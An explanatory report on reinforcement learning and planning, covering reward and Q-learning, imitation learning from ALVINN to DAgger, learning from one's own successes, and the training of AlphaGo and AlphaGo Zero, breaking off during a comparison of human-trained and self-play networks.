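# Reinforcement learning and autonomous planning in learned agents

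## The basic ideas of reward learning, supervised learning and planning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores later. It is not told which action was right. In supervised learning, the more common way to train a neural network, the system learns from examples paired with correct answers.

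Trial-and-error machines are about as old as computers. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, quotes a 1948 report in which Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system". The machine would make random choices where it had no rule, keep them after a pleasure stimulus and cancel them after a pain stimulus. In the early 1960s Donald Michie described a noughts-and-crosses player made of matchboxes, one for each position, holding coloured beads that stood for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose each move, then after the game added beads to the boxes used or removed beads from them, depending on the result. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro combined trial and error with a neural network in a backgammon program that, according to Sutton and Barto, eventually outplayed the best humans. Engineers have since used reward to train Go programs,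 robots and language models.

A program that beats a backgammon champion may be looking ahead, or it may have stored how well games usually turn out from a very large range of positions. It is hard to tell which by watching it play, and much of the dispute about planning in learned systems stems from that difficulty.

### Agent, reward and return

An agent is any system that observes a situation, acts on it and observes what follows. The state is the information the agent has about its surroundings at a given moment. For a chess program, the state is the position on the board and an action is a move. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will. Sutton and Barto include a robot's motors in the environment, as well as the computation that produces the reward, even if it runs inside the same machine.

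The reward is a single number that the agent receives after each action. In chess it might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding the agent for intermediate successes such as captured pieces, because it might learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game. The designer uses the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, and the agent has to learn how to achieve it.

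What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes at once, 0.9 if it comes a step later and 0.81 a step after that. With $\gamma = 0$ the agent is short-sighted and only the next reward matters. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end: a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at a discount of 0.9. The same sum has a shorter form,

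$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

so the return from now equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step. This small identity is what allows an agent to learn before a task is over.

A policy is the rule, today usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its actions. The probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$ is written $\pi(a \mid s)$. A value function estimates the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state. Reward and value can differ greatly. For example, a queen sacrifice in chess brings no reward but can have a high value because a win usually follows. Rewards come directly from the environment, while the agent has to estimate values repeatedly from experience. Sutton and Barto call the central role of this estimation arguably the field's most important lesson in six decades.

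### Feedback that instructs and feedback that evaluates

Sutton and Barto distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning by the feedback each uses. Reinforcement learning uses information that "evaluates the actions taken rather than instructs by giving correct actions". Supervised learning uses instructive feedback, which is the same whatever the learner did. A photograph of a cat is labelled "cat" whether the network guessed dog or lorry. Evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action taken. An agent that scores 0.6 with one move can't tell from that score whether another move would have scored 0.9 or 0.1.

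A score gives much less information per example than a label. A label that singles out one of 1,000 equally likely answers carries about 10 bits, while a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one. The argument for using rewards anyway is that suitable labels are not always available. Sutton and Barto argue that when an agent's actions change what it meets next, it is often impractical to collect examples that are both correct and representative of all the situations in which it must act. If nobody knows the right action, nobody can label it, but a good result may still be easy to recognise.

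Reinforcement learning is easy to confuse with supervised learning. Sutton and Barto complain that neural-network pioneers of the 1960s, including Frank Rosenblatt, used the language of reward and punishment for systems that learned from labelled examples. A network's error is not a reward in the sense used here, because computing the error requires the correct answer. The two methods can be combined, as in Tesauro's backgammon program. Backgammon has roughly $10^{20}$ states, so an agent can visit only a tiny fraction of them, and the program relied on its network to apply what it had learned to similar positions. Supervised learning methods provide this ability to generalise, and Sutton and Barto say that reinforcement learning needs them most for this purpose.

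### Exploration and credit

Because a score covers only the action taken, the agent must try other actions to learn about them. Sutton and Barto tested a greedy agent, which always took the action with the best average reward so far, on 2,000 random problems. Each problem had ten actions whose average rewards the agent did not know, and the agent made 1,000 choices per problem. Its reward levelled off at about 1 per step, compared with a best possible reward of about 1.55. It found the best action in only around a third of the problems. In the others, its first tries of that action happened to give low rewards, and it never tried the action again.

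An agent that chose at random one time in ten did better in the long run, but it never stopped making random choices. Even after it had found the best action, it took that action at most 91% of the time, 90% by deliberate choice and 1% by chance. Sutton and Barto know of no general solution to this trade-off between exploring and exploiting. The trade-off does not arise in supervised learning, at least in its pure form.

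Delayed reward causes a separate problem. A game won after forty moves yields a single +1, even though some of the moves may have been blunders. The system must distribute credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it, which Marvin Minsky named the credit-assignment problem in 1961. Michie's matchboxes did this crudely, since a blunder in a won game earned extra beads along with the good moves, and it took many more games to tell them apart. A value function does it more precisely, because the agent can immediately credit a move into a position from which it has usually won.

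### Q-learning on a short corridor

Chris Watkins's Q-learning, from 1989, is the classic method of this kind. The agent keeps a table with a number $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state, its current estimate of the return from that action if it acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects one entry:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\right]$$

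The first two terms in the bracket, the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state, add up to a new estimate of the return. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error, and the step size $\alpha$ (alpha) sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

For example, a corridor has three cells and an exit at the far end. Three moves forward lead out, and the last earns a reward of 1. All other moves earn nothing. Every entry in the table starts at 0, the discount is 0.9 and the step size is 0.5.

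On the first successful run, the first and middle moves bring no reward and lead to cells whose values are still 0, so their entries stay at 0. The last move brings a reward of 1, and its entry rises to $0 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0) = 0.5$. On the second run, the middle move leads to a cell whose best action is now worth 0.5, so its entry becomes $0.5 \times (0.9 \times 0.5) = 0.225$. The last move's entry rises to $0.5 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.75$. The first move's entry doesn't rise until the third run.

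| After run | First move | Middle move | Last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

With each run, the reward spreads back by one more move, and the estimated values converge to the discounted returns. The agent learns the other values in the table by exploring. Stepping back from the middle cell leads to the first cell, whose best action is worth 0.81 in the limit, so this step is worth $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$, compared with 0.9 for going forward. An agent that chooses the action with the higher value walks straight to the exit.

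Q-learning with a table converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and, where outcomes are random, the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Replacing the table with a neural network removes that guarantee, and training can become unstable.

Q-learning estimates the value of actions under the best possible policy, which may differ from the agent's actual behaviour. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent walks beside a cliff, loses 1 point per step and 100 for a fall, and makes one move in ten at random. Q-learning found the shortest path, along the edge, and the agent occasionally fell off. A related method, Sarsa, scores each move by what the agent actually does next, including random moves. It took a longer path and lost fewer points during training.

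### Changing the policy directly

An agent can also learn without a table of values, by adjusting the policy itself. If $\theta$ (theta) stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy network, the simplest policy-gradient rule is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta)$$

The gradient term, the one with the triangle, is the direction in which a small change to the network most increases the log-probability of the action just taken. The rule moves the network in that direction by an amount that depends on the return that followed. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions by comparing two adjustable preferences, which start out equal, so each action has probability 0.5. The agent takes the left action and gets a return of 1. With a step size of 0.5, the probability of going left rises to about 0.62. A return of 0 would not have changed it.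 Engineers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from $G_t$, so that a worse-than-average result lowers the probability of the action that led to it.

Removing $G_t$ from the formula and replacing the agent's own action with the correct answer gives the ordinary supervised learning update. The two methods can therefore train the same network with almost the same arithmetic, but they differ in where the action comes from and what determines its weight.

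A language model, for example, is a network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The token that does follow is the correct answer, and the update raises its probability. Researchers often call this self-supervised learning, because the text supplies the labels and no person has to write them. The feedback is still instructive, because the correct token is the same whatever the network predicted. When developers later train such a model with reward, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

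### World models and planning

Everything so far has been model-free. The corridor agent has only the numbers in its table, with no record that the middle cell leads to the last one. A world model is a representation that predicts what an action will lead to, and a model-based agent consults or learns from one.

Sutton and Barto use an agent called Dyna-Q to show how much real experience this can save. It uses the Q-learning update and also remembers what followed each action it has tried in each cell of a maze. Between real steps, it picks remembered moves at random and updates the table as though they had just happened again. In a maze of 47 cells, an agent without these extra updates needed about 25 episodes (complete runs from start to goal) to find a near-optimal route. With five extra updates per real step it needed about five episodes, and with fifty it needed three. Sutton and Barto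 point out that the comparison somewhat overstates the model's benefit, since plain Q-learning passes reward back only one step at a time and other model-free methods would have done better.

Planning can also fail when the model is out of date. In another maze, Sutton and Barto opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old route intact. Dyna-Q never switched to the shortcut because its model didn't include it, and further planning with that model only reinforced the old route.

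Sutton and Barto call all of this planning, which they define as any way of deciding on a course of action by considering future situations before they occur. But Dyna-Q still chooses each move by looking it up in a table, as the corridor agent does. It uses simulated experience to improve that table, and this experience need not involve its current situation. Decision-time planning is a narrower category, in which the agent chooses its next action by predicting the consequences of possible courses of action from its current situation.

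Researchers used to define this ability by way of an explicit world model, which settles the matter for model-free agents before anyone has examined one. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to find out whether a model-free network that solves box-pushing puzzles plans internally, so they dropped that requirement. They treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions and set three conditions:

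- The agent forms plans.
- It evaluates them by predicting their consequences, by whatever method.
- The plans influence what it does.

The corridor agent fails at the start. A Q-value predicts consequences, but only as a single number for a single action, and the table contains no sequences of moves.

Sutton and Barto's noughts-and-crosses player is a harder case. For each possible move, it looks up the estimated chance of winning from the resulting position, and it usually picks the move with the highest estimate. It learns to set traps several moves deep against a short-sighted opponent, although it has no model of the opponent and does not search sequences of moves. A human who set such a trap would have planned it, but the program has only learned that certain positions tend to end in wins. Far-sighted behaviour is therefore weak evidence of planning. Establishing the three conditions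 requires looking at what happens inside the system or finding a test that a system relying only on stored values would fail.

The requirement that plans influence action also excludes a system that produces a plan, even a very good one, but then acts for unrelated reasons. This possibility matters for language models because they can write out a plan in full.

Bush and colleagues call their definition pragmatic. It is lenient about the quality of planning, with no minimum length for a plan and no standard of accuracy for the predictions, so an agent that compares two clumsy two-step plans can meet it. Systems that meet the definition can therefore differ in how far ahead and how well they plan.

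### Five questions about autonomy

Planning must meet further requirements to be called "autonomous", and people who disagree about a system often have different requirements in mind. This report separates them into the five questions below, using its own division. A system can meet some of these requirements and not others. For example, a traditional chess program searches through millions of positions without help but does not learn from its losses, while the corridor agent learns from every run but does not plan.

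1. **Does the system form plans itself?** The three conditions above apply here. A system that carries out a list of steps written by its user may do useful work without meeting them.

2. **Does it manage without an outside search program or checker?** Engineers often connect a learned network to a hand-written program that tries out sequences of moves, or to one that rejects faulty plans. The combination may plan well even if the network alone cannot. Where the agent ends is partly a matter of choice, and Sutton and Barto allow a policy to contain a search process. Any claim about such a system should therefore specify which parts it covers.

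3. **Does it work for long without human correction?** Small error rates add up. If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and the system cannot repair a failure, it completes 100 steps in a row only about 37% of the time. Long tasks therefore test whether a system notices and fixes its mistakes, as well as how rarely it makes them.

4. **Does it choose its own goals?** In the standard framework it does not, by definition, because the reward lies outside the agent and sets its task. An agent may settle on intermediate goals, such as reaching the middle of the corridor, but these matter only because the designer put a reward at the exit. Sutton and Barto state as a hypothesis that maximising a sum of rewards can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. Even if that is right, somebody or something still has to supply the reward.

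5. **Does it go on learning from results after training?** The agents in Sutton and Barto's examples learn while they act. As long as its step size stays above zero, the noughts-and-crosses player keeps adapting to an opponent whose play slowly changes. Developers of large neural networks usually freeze the adjustable numbers before release. Such a network can still use what it has seen earlier in a task, as long as that remains in its input or in saved notes, but the network itself stays the same.

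## Driving by imitation and the limits of copying an expert

In imitation learning, a system can learn to act without any reward, through supervised learning with an expert's actions as the labels. People who think a capable agent needs reward usually argue that an imitator's small errors accumulate and that it can't outperform the expert. Each claim is true only under some conditions.

### A van that learned to steer

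ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Dean Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version on artificial road images rather than on a human's driving. Each of the 1,200 images was labelled with the turn that would bring the van back to the centre of the road. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

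Artificial roads were slow to produce, and a network trained on gentle curves became confused at a sharp one. Pomerleau therefore switched to a human teacher, as described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991). A person drove at about 4 miles per hour while the network learned to match the driver's current steering direction from each camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels. After about five minutes, the network could steer by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, even on stretches of road it had never seen.

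A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of a van recovering after it strays towards the edge. The network will stray sooner or later, and it has not been trained to recover. Pomerleau foresaw this problem in 1989. He used software to shift each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared off-centre. He then paired each of the 14 shifted images with a steering direction that would bring the van back.

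The trick worked because Pomerleau could calculate the correct steering direction from the geometry of the road. ALVINN was still far from planning, because the network turned one image into one steering direction, with no destination and no prediction of what would follow. At a fork, the 1989 version often swung between the two branches.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned ALVINN's problem into a general result. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's error rate, meaning how often it picks a different action from the expert's in the situations the expert gets into. If $J$ stands for the expected total cost, $\pi^*$ for the expert and $\hat\pi$ for the learner, then

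$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to go wrong, since the probability of at least one error in a run is at most $T\epsilon$. The other comes from the steps that follow the first error, when the learner may be in a state that its training data doesn't cover because the expert never went there, and may incur the maximum loss on every remaining step.

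With an error rate of 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost is $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$. If each error added one point and had no further consequences, the extra cost would be only 0.1. For a task of 1,000 steps, the bound rises to 1,000, the worst possible score, while isolated errors would add 1.

Many tasks stay well below this upper bound, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the quadratic growth does occur in some problems. They give a formula for a system that predicts a sequence and uses its own previous output as the next input. In their example, an error makes every later output wrong until another error cancels it. At the same error rate and length, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, which is about half the bound, mainly because the first error comes,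 on average, partway through the run.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also proposed a remedy that needs no image-shifting. They called it DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation, and in its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself and drifts wherever it drifts.
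3. The expert labels every situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The new examples join the old ones, the learner trains on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

If training goes well, the extra cost is now about $uT\epsilon$, which grows in proportion to the task's length. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $u$ is 5, the 100-step example has an extra cost of about 0.5. If even the expert can't recover from a mistake, such as driving off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the improvement disappears.

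Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A human supplied the steering, and the learner was a linear formula applied to the pixels. Recording more human laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each using one lap of about 1,000 images, the learner never fell off.

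A similar test used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The planner could read the game's internal state and simulate exactly what each action would do, while the learner received only features of the screen. A learner trained only on the planner's recordings often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped from some distance away and its recordings never showed Mario pressed against a wall. The learner trained with DAgger reached those positions, received labels for them and learned to get free. It acquired some of a planner's behaviour, but it chose its actions using a fixed formula, without simulation.

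DAgger uses no reward. Its feedback consists of correct actions, yet errors stop compounding, at least where recovery is possible. Drift is therefore a reason to train the learner on situations its own actions lead to, but not in itself a reason to use reward. Reinforcement learning trains on such situations by default.

DAgger does need an expert who stays available, for some 15,000 images in the kart game. It also ignores how much each mistake matters. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, note that such methods "neither require nor benefit from information about the cost of actions". A wrong turn in the middle of a wide track counts the same as one at the edge. Their later method adds cost information, which brings imitation much closer to reward learning.

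### When long tasks carry no extra penalty

Even without DAgger, the quadratic penalty isn't inevitable, because it depends on measuring errors and accumulating costs per step. Suppose a whole run costs at most 1 however long it lasts, as in a task that the learner either passes or fails. Let $\delta$ (delta) be the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. If it never departs, its result is the same as the expert's, so its extra cost is at most $\delta$, a bound that doesn't include the length of the task.

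A copier can make $\delta$ small without needing more recordings for longer tasks. Suppose the learner chooses among a million candidate policies and takes one that agrees with the expert on all of 2,000 independently recorded runs. A candidate that would depart from the expert in at least 1% of runs passes this test with a probability of at most $0.99^{2000}$, or about 2 in a billion. Across a million candidates, the chance that any such candidate passes is at most about 0.2%. This bound does not depend on the number of steps in a run.

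The argument requires that the expert always do the same thing in the same situation, that one of the candidates match the expert exactly, and that the learner use a single policy throughout. With a separate policy for every step, the number of combinations multiplies with each step, and the recordings needed grow with the length of the task. A large network trained on a consistent expert may come close to meeting these conditions. The kart experiment probably didn't, since human steering varies and a linear formula is unlikely to reproduce it. This may be part of the reason extra laps didn't help.

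### A copy that plays better than its teachers

The other objection to imitation is that a copier can at best equal its teacher. This is true of a perfectly faithful copy of several experts. A network trained to predict what a group of players will do learns the average of their choices. If all the players face the same positions, the network's expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best player's.

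Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a way around this limit in chess. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next characters in written records of online games. Each network was trained only on games by players below a certain rating, and received no board, rules or player ratings. They then measured the networks' strength against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three difficulty settings.

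The networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly the network favours the most probable move. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move with the probability it learned from its training data, and near 0 it nearly always picks the most likely one.

Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote. If three players each blunder in a different one of three positions and find the right move in the other two, each player is right two times out of three. So is a network that plays each move as often as the group does. But in each position two of the three players choose the right move, so a network that always picks the most common move is right every time.

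When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature of the chess network trained on the weakest players, its average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, rose by only about 2 percentage points per move. The gain came mostly from large improvements in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote removes occasional blunders.

A vote can't remove a mistake that most of the voters make. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that those players' errors were too alike. They measured less variety in the stronger players' moves, but only in positions common enough to compare, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. They also say that the effect gives no evidence of solutions a human expert could not have devised. So an imitator can outplay every individual teacher, but it can do no better than the group's most popular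 move in each position. To find a better move that most of the group overlooks, the learner needs information about results.

### Copying only what worked

Supervised learning can also use results, most simply by discarding the failures and copying the rest. Suppose a player chooses equally often between a solid opening, which wins 60% of the time, and a risky one, which wins 30%. In 100 games, the solid opening produces 30 wins and the risky one 15. A network that copies only the 45 winning games will choose the solid opening two-thirds of the time and win 50% of its games, compared with 45% for the player it learned from.

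A related method, return-conditioned supervised learning, keeps all the games but adds the final result to the network's input. During training, the network learns which moves go with wins and which with losses. During play, the operator sets that input to "win". In the example, the network again plays the solid opening two-thirds of the time, because that opening accounts for two-thirds of the wins. The method can learn from failures as well as successes, and it works with graded scores. However, it can favor choices that led to high returns only by luck. If a lottery ticket pays 100 once in a thousand tries and a safe choice always pays 1, a network given a target return of 100 will buy the ticket, even though it pays only 0.1 on average.

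Both methods stop improving after one step if the data stay the same. Training longer on the 45 wins only brings the network closer to playing the solid opening two-thirds of the time. But if the improved network plays new games and copies its own wins, it plays the solid opening 80% of the time after one round and 89% after two. Its win rate rises from 50% to 54% and then to about 57%, approaching the solid opening's 60% win rate.

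### Reward as a filter on the learner's own attempts

This loop is very close to reinforcement learning. Because the policy-gradient rule weights each update by the return, a failed attempt with a return of 0 changes nothing, while a success with a return of 1 gives exactly the supervised update, with the agent's own actions in place of an expert's. For a policy with success rate $p$, averaging over all attempts gives

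$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p \times \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta) \;\middle|\; \text{success}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the ordinary supervised learning gradient on the successful attempts, and the factor $p$ only sets the size of the step. So when rewards are 0 or 1, reinforcement learning is, in a precise sense, supervised learning on the learner's own attempts that earned a reward of 1.

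An agent that copies its own attempts without selecting among them learns nothing on average, however many it copies. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that if every attempt earns a reward of 1, the average update is zero. The probabilities of all possible attempts must add up to 1, so the updates that try to raise each one cancel out when weighted by how often each attempt occurs.

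Fresh attempts are just as essential, because the equation holds only for attempts by the current policy. After each update, the old successes are those of a slightly worse agent. New attempts also make rare successes easier to build on. A winning idea that turns up once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in the next 1,000. Once the agent has learned to try it more often, variations on it become common enough for the reward to select among them. Repeating this process can take an agent far beyond its original data. But if the idea turns up once in a million attempts, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly all fail and the update will be zero. Imitation is therefore a useful start, because it can make the first successes frequent enough to learn from.

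The reduction is less exact for reinforcement learning in general. With a baseline, the agent also learns to avoid what it did in failed attempts, which it can't learn by only copying correct answers. A filter that keeps or rejects whole attempts has the same weakness as Michie's matchboxes, because the agent also learns to copy the blunders in a won game.

### Why the detour through reward can pay

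Swamy and colleagues asked why learning a reward first helps when developers adjust language models to human preferences. The data are pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. A developer can train the language model directly to favour the preferred answers, or first train a second network, a reward model, to score answers and then use those scores to reward the language model's new attempts. The second procedure usually works better, even though neither the reward model nor the language model's own attempts add any information to what was already in the pairs.

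Swamy and colleagues prove that the two procedures end up at the same policy under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent equivalent sets of solutions, and the proof also assumes perfect optimisation. The practical advantage must therefore come from something these conditions leave out. After experiments on text summarisation, they favour the explanation that checking an answer is easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. If this holds for a language task, a limited set of examples may be enough to learn a good checker but not a good solver. Reward training then only has to search among the policies that are best according to some simple checker, a much smaller set than all possible policies. They also tested several rival explanations, such as that the second procedure simply keeps the model closer to its starting point, and found more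 evidence against those, though they don't claim to have ruled them out.

The puzzle arises because the reward model comes from the same fixed data as everything else. When the reward comes from outside, such as from the result of a chess game or a program test, each new attempt provides information that was not in the original data and that the expert may not have known. An attempt provides only about 0.08 bits when one in a hundred succeeds, so the method depends on attempts that take little time and computing. A board game such as Go easily meets this condition, because the rules alone decide who has won and a program can play against itself for as long as computers are available.

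## AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, trained on human games and on self-play

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess, so no computer can examine every continuation. Google DeepMind built two Go programs that allow an unusually direct comparison between learning by imitation and learning from reward. AlphaGo began by learning from human games, while AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. Both relied on a search program written by people, which makes it harder to say how much of their planning was learned.

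### AlphaGo's three networks

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained AlphaGo in stages. In the first stage, a policy network learned to imitate human players by predicting their moves in 28.4 million positions, taken from online games by highly ranked players on the KGS Go server. On positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups at the time.

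In the second stage, a copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. It received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a policy-gradient rule adjusted it after each batch of games. After one day and about 1.3 million games, it beat the network it had started from more than 80% of the time. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the network ran none. An earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

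In the third stage, a value network learned to predict the winner from a position. When trained on human games, the network memorised them, because successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same final result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then had the reward-trained network play more than 30 million games and trained the value network on a single position from each. Its error on new positions fell to 0.234, close to the 0.226 on the training positions. The KGS collection held only 160,000 human games, so it could not have supplied that many unrelated positions.

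### How the search chooses a move

Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position and concentrates on the promising ones. For each move $a$ from a position $s$, the program stores three numbers. The prior $P$ is the probability the policy network assigned to the move. The visit count $N$ is the number of times the search has tried the move. The mean value $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search reached through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

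Suppose a position has three legal moves and the program has already run nine simulations:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Mean value | Bonus | Value plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.257 | 0.357 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.425 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The tenth simulation begins with selection. The program picks the move with the highest sum of mean value and bonus, where the bonus is

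$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The constant $c$, here 1, sets how much the search explores. A move gets a large bonus if the policy network rated it highly or the search has rarely tried it. B has the highest total, so the program follows B and then picks the opponent's reply in the same way, from the opponent's point of view. Suppose it picks a reply, Y, that the search has never tried.

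Next comes expansion. The program adds the position after B and Y to the tree, and the policy network supplies priors for the moves available there. (AlphaGo waited until about 40 simulations had reached a position before adding it. AlphaGo Zero adds it at once.)

AlphaGo then evaluated the new position by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a rollout, a quick game played to the end by a much simpler and faster move predictor. If the value network gives 0.2 and the rollout ends in a loss, the evaluation is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times (-1) = -0.4$.

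In the last step, backup, the program carries this result back up the path. The opponent's good reply gave B's fourth visit a value of $-0.4$, so B's mean value drops from 0.20 to $(3 \times 0.20 - 0.4)/4 = 0.05$. B's total falls to 0.24, while A's rises slightly to 0.371 and C's to 0.316, so the program will try A in the next simulation.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a few unusual evaluations affect the visit count less than the mean evaluation. The procedure meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning because it forms sequences of moves, evaluates where they lead, and chooses accordingly. People wrote this procedure, which uses the networks to evaluate moves and positions.

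AlphaGo played better when its search took its priors from the policy network trained on human moves rather than the reward-trained one, even though the human-trained network was the weaker player by itself. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while reward training concentrates on a single best one. The reward-trained network contributed to the finished program by generating the games used to train the value network.

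In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. It evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did in its match against Garry Kasparov. An improved version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games and the rollouts. AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which takes a board position and its recent history and outputs both move probabilities $p$ and a value $v$. The network starts with random weights, and training repeats this cycle:

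1. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. It records every position, the share of visits each move received, and the eventual winner.
2. The network trains on these records, so that its move probabilities come closer to the visit shares and its value comes closer to the result.
3. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, with search on both sides. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over and generates the next games.

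A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from. The training rule reduces the error

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here $z$ is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and $\pi_a$ is the share of visits that the search gave to move $a$.

In the three-move example, suppose the search runs 100 simulations and ends with 20 visits to A, 10 to B and 70 to C. The network had given C a probability of only 0.1, but the search found continuations that made it look best. The network's new targets are the shares of visits, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The second part of the error starts at about 1.83 and falls to 0.80 if the network matches these targets exactly. If the network predicted a value of 0.1 and the player won, the first part adds $(1-0.1)^2 = 0.81$.

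AlphaGo Zero's network update is supervised learning, like the first AlphaGo's training on human moves, but the system made the targets itself by searching and by playing the game out. The reward is the game's result, which trains the value estimates that guide later searches. AlphaGo Zero is a reinforcement learning system because of the whole cycle of self-play, search and training, since the network update alone looks like imitation of a slightly better player.

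The search targets also help with credit assignment. A simple policy-gradient rule lowers the probability of every move in a lost game, including the good ones. AlphaGo Zero's search produces a separate target for each position, so a good move in a lost game still gets a high target probability if the search favoured it.

A loop that trains on its own output could reinforce its mistakes. The rules of Go provide a check, because every game ends in a position that a program can score exactly. Near the end of a game, simulations can reach finished positions, so even a poor network gets some accurate information there. Better values for late positions can then improve the search from earlier ones, much as reward spreads backwards through the corridor in Q-learning.

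Self-play also provides an evenly matched opponent at every stage. Either player can win an even game, so the result carries close to one bit of information, while a beginner who loses every game to a champion learns little. To keep the games varied, AlphaGo Zero chose each of its first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them, and added random noise to the prior move probabilities at the start of each search.

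### The same network trained on human games

For a controlled comparison in the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture as the self-play network, to predict human moves from KGS games. They measured how well each network played when paired with search, and how often it predicted the moves in a separate collection of professional games. After three days of training, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the professionals' moves and the self-play network predicted 49.0%.

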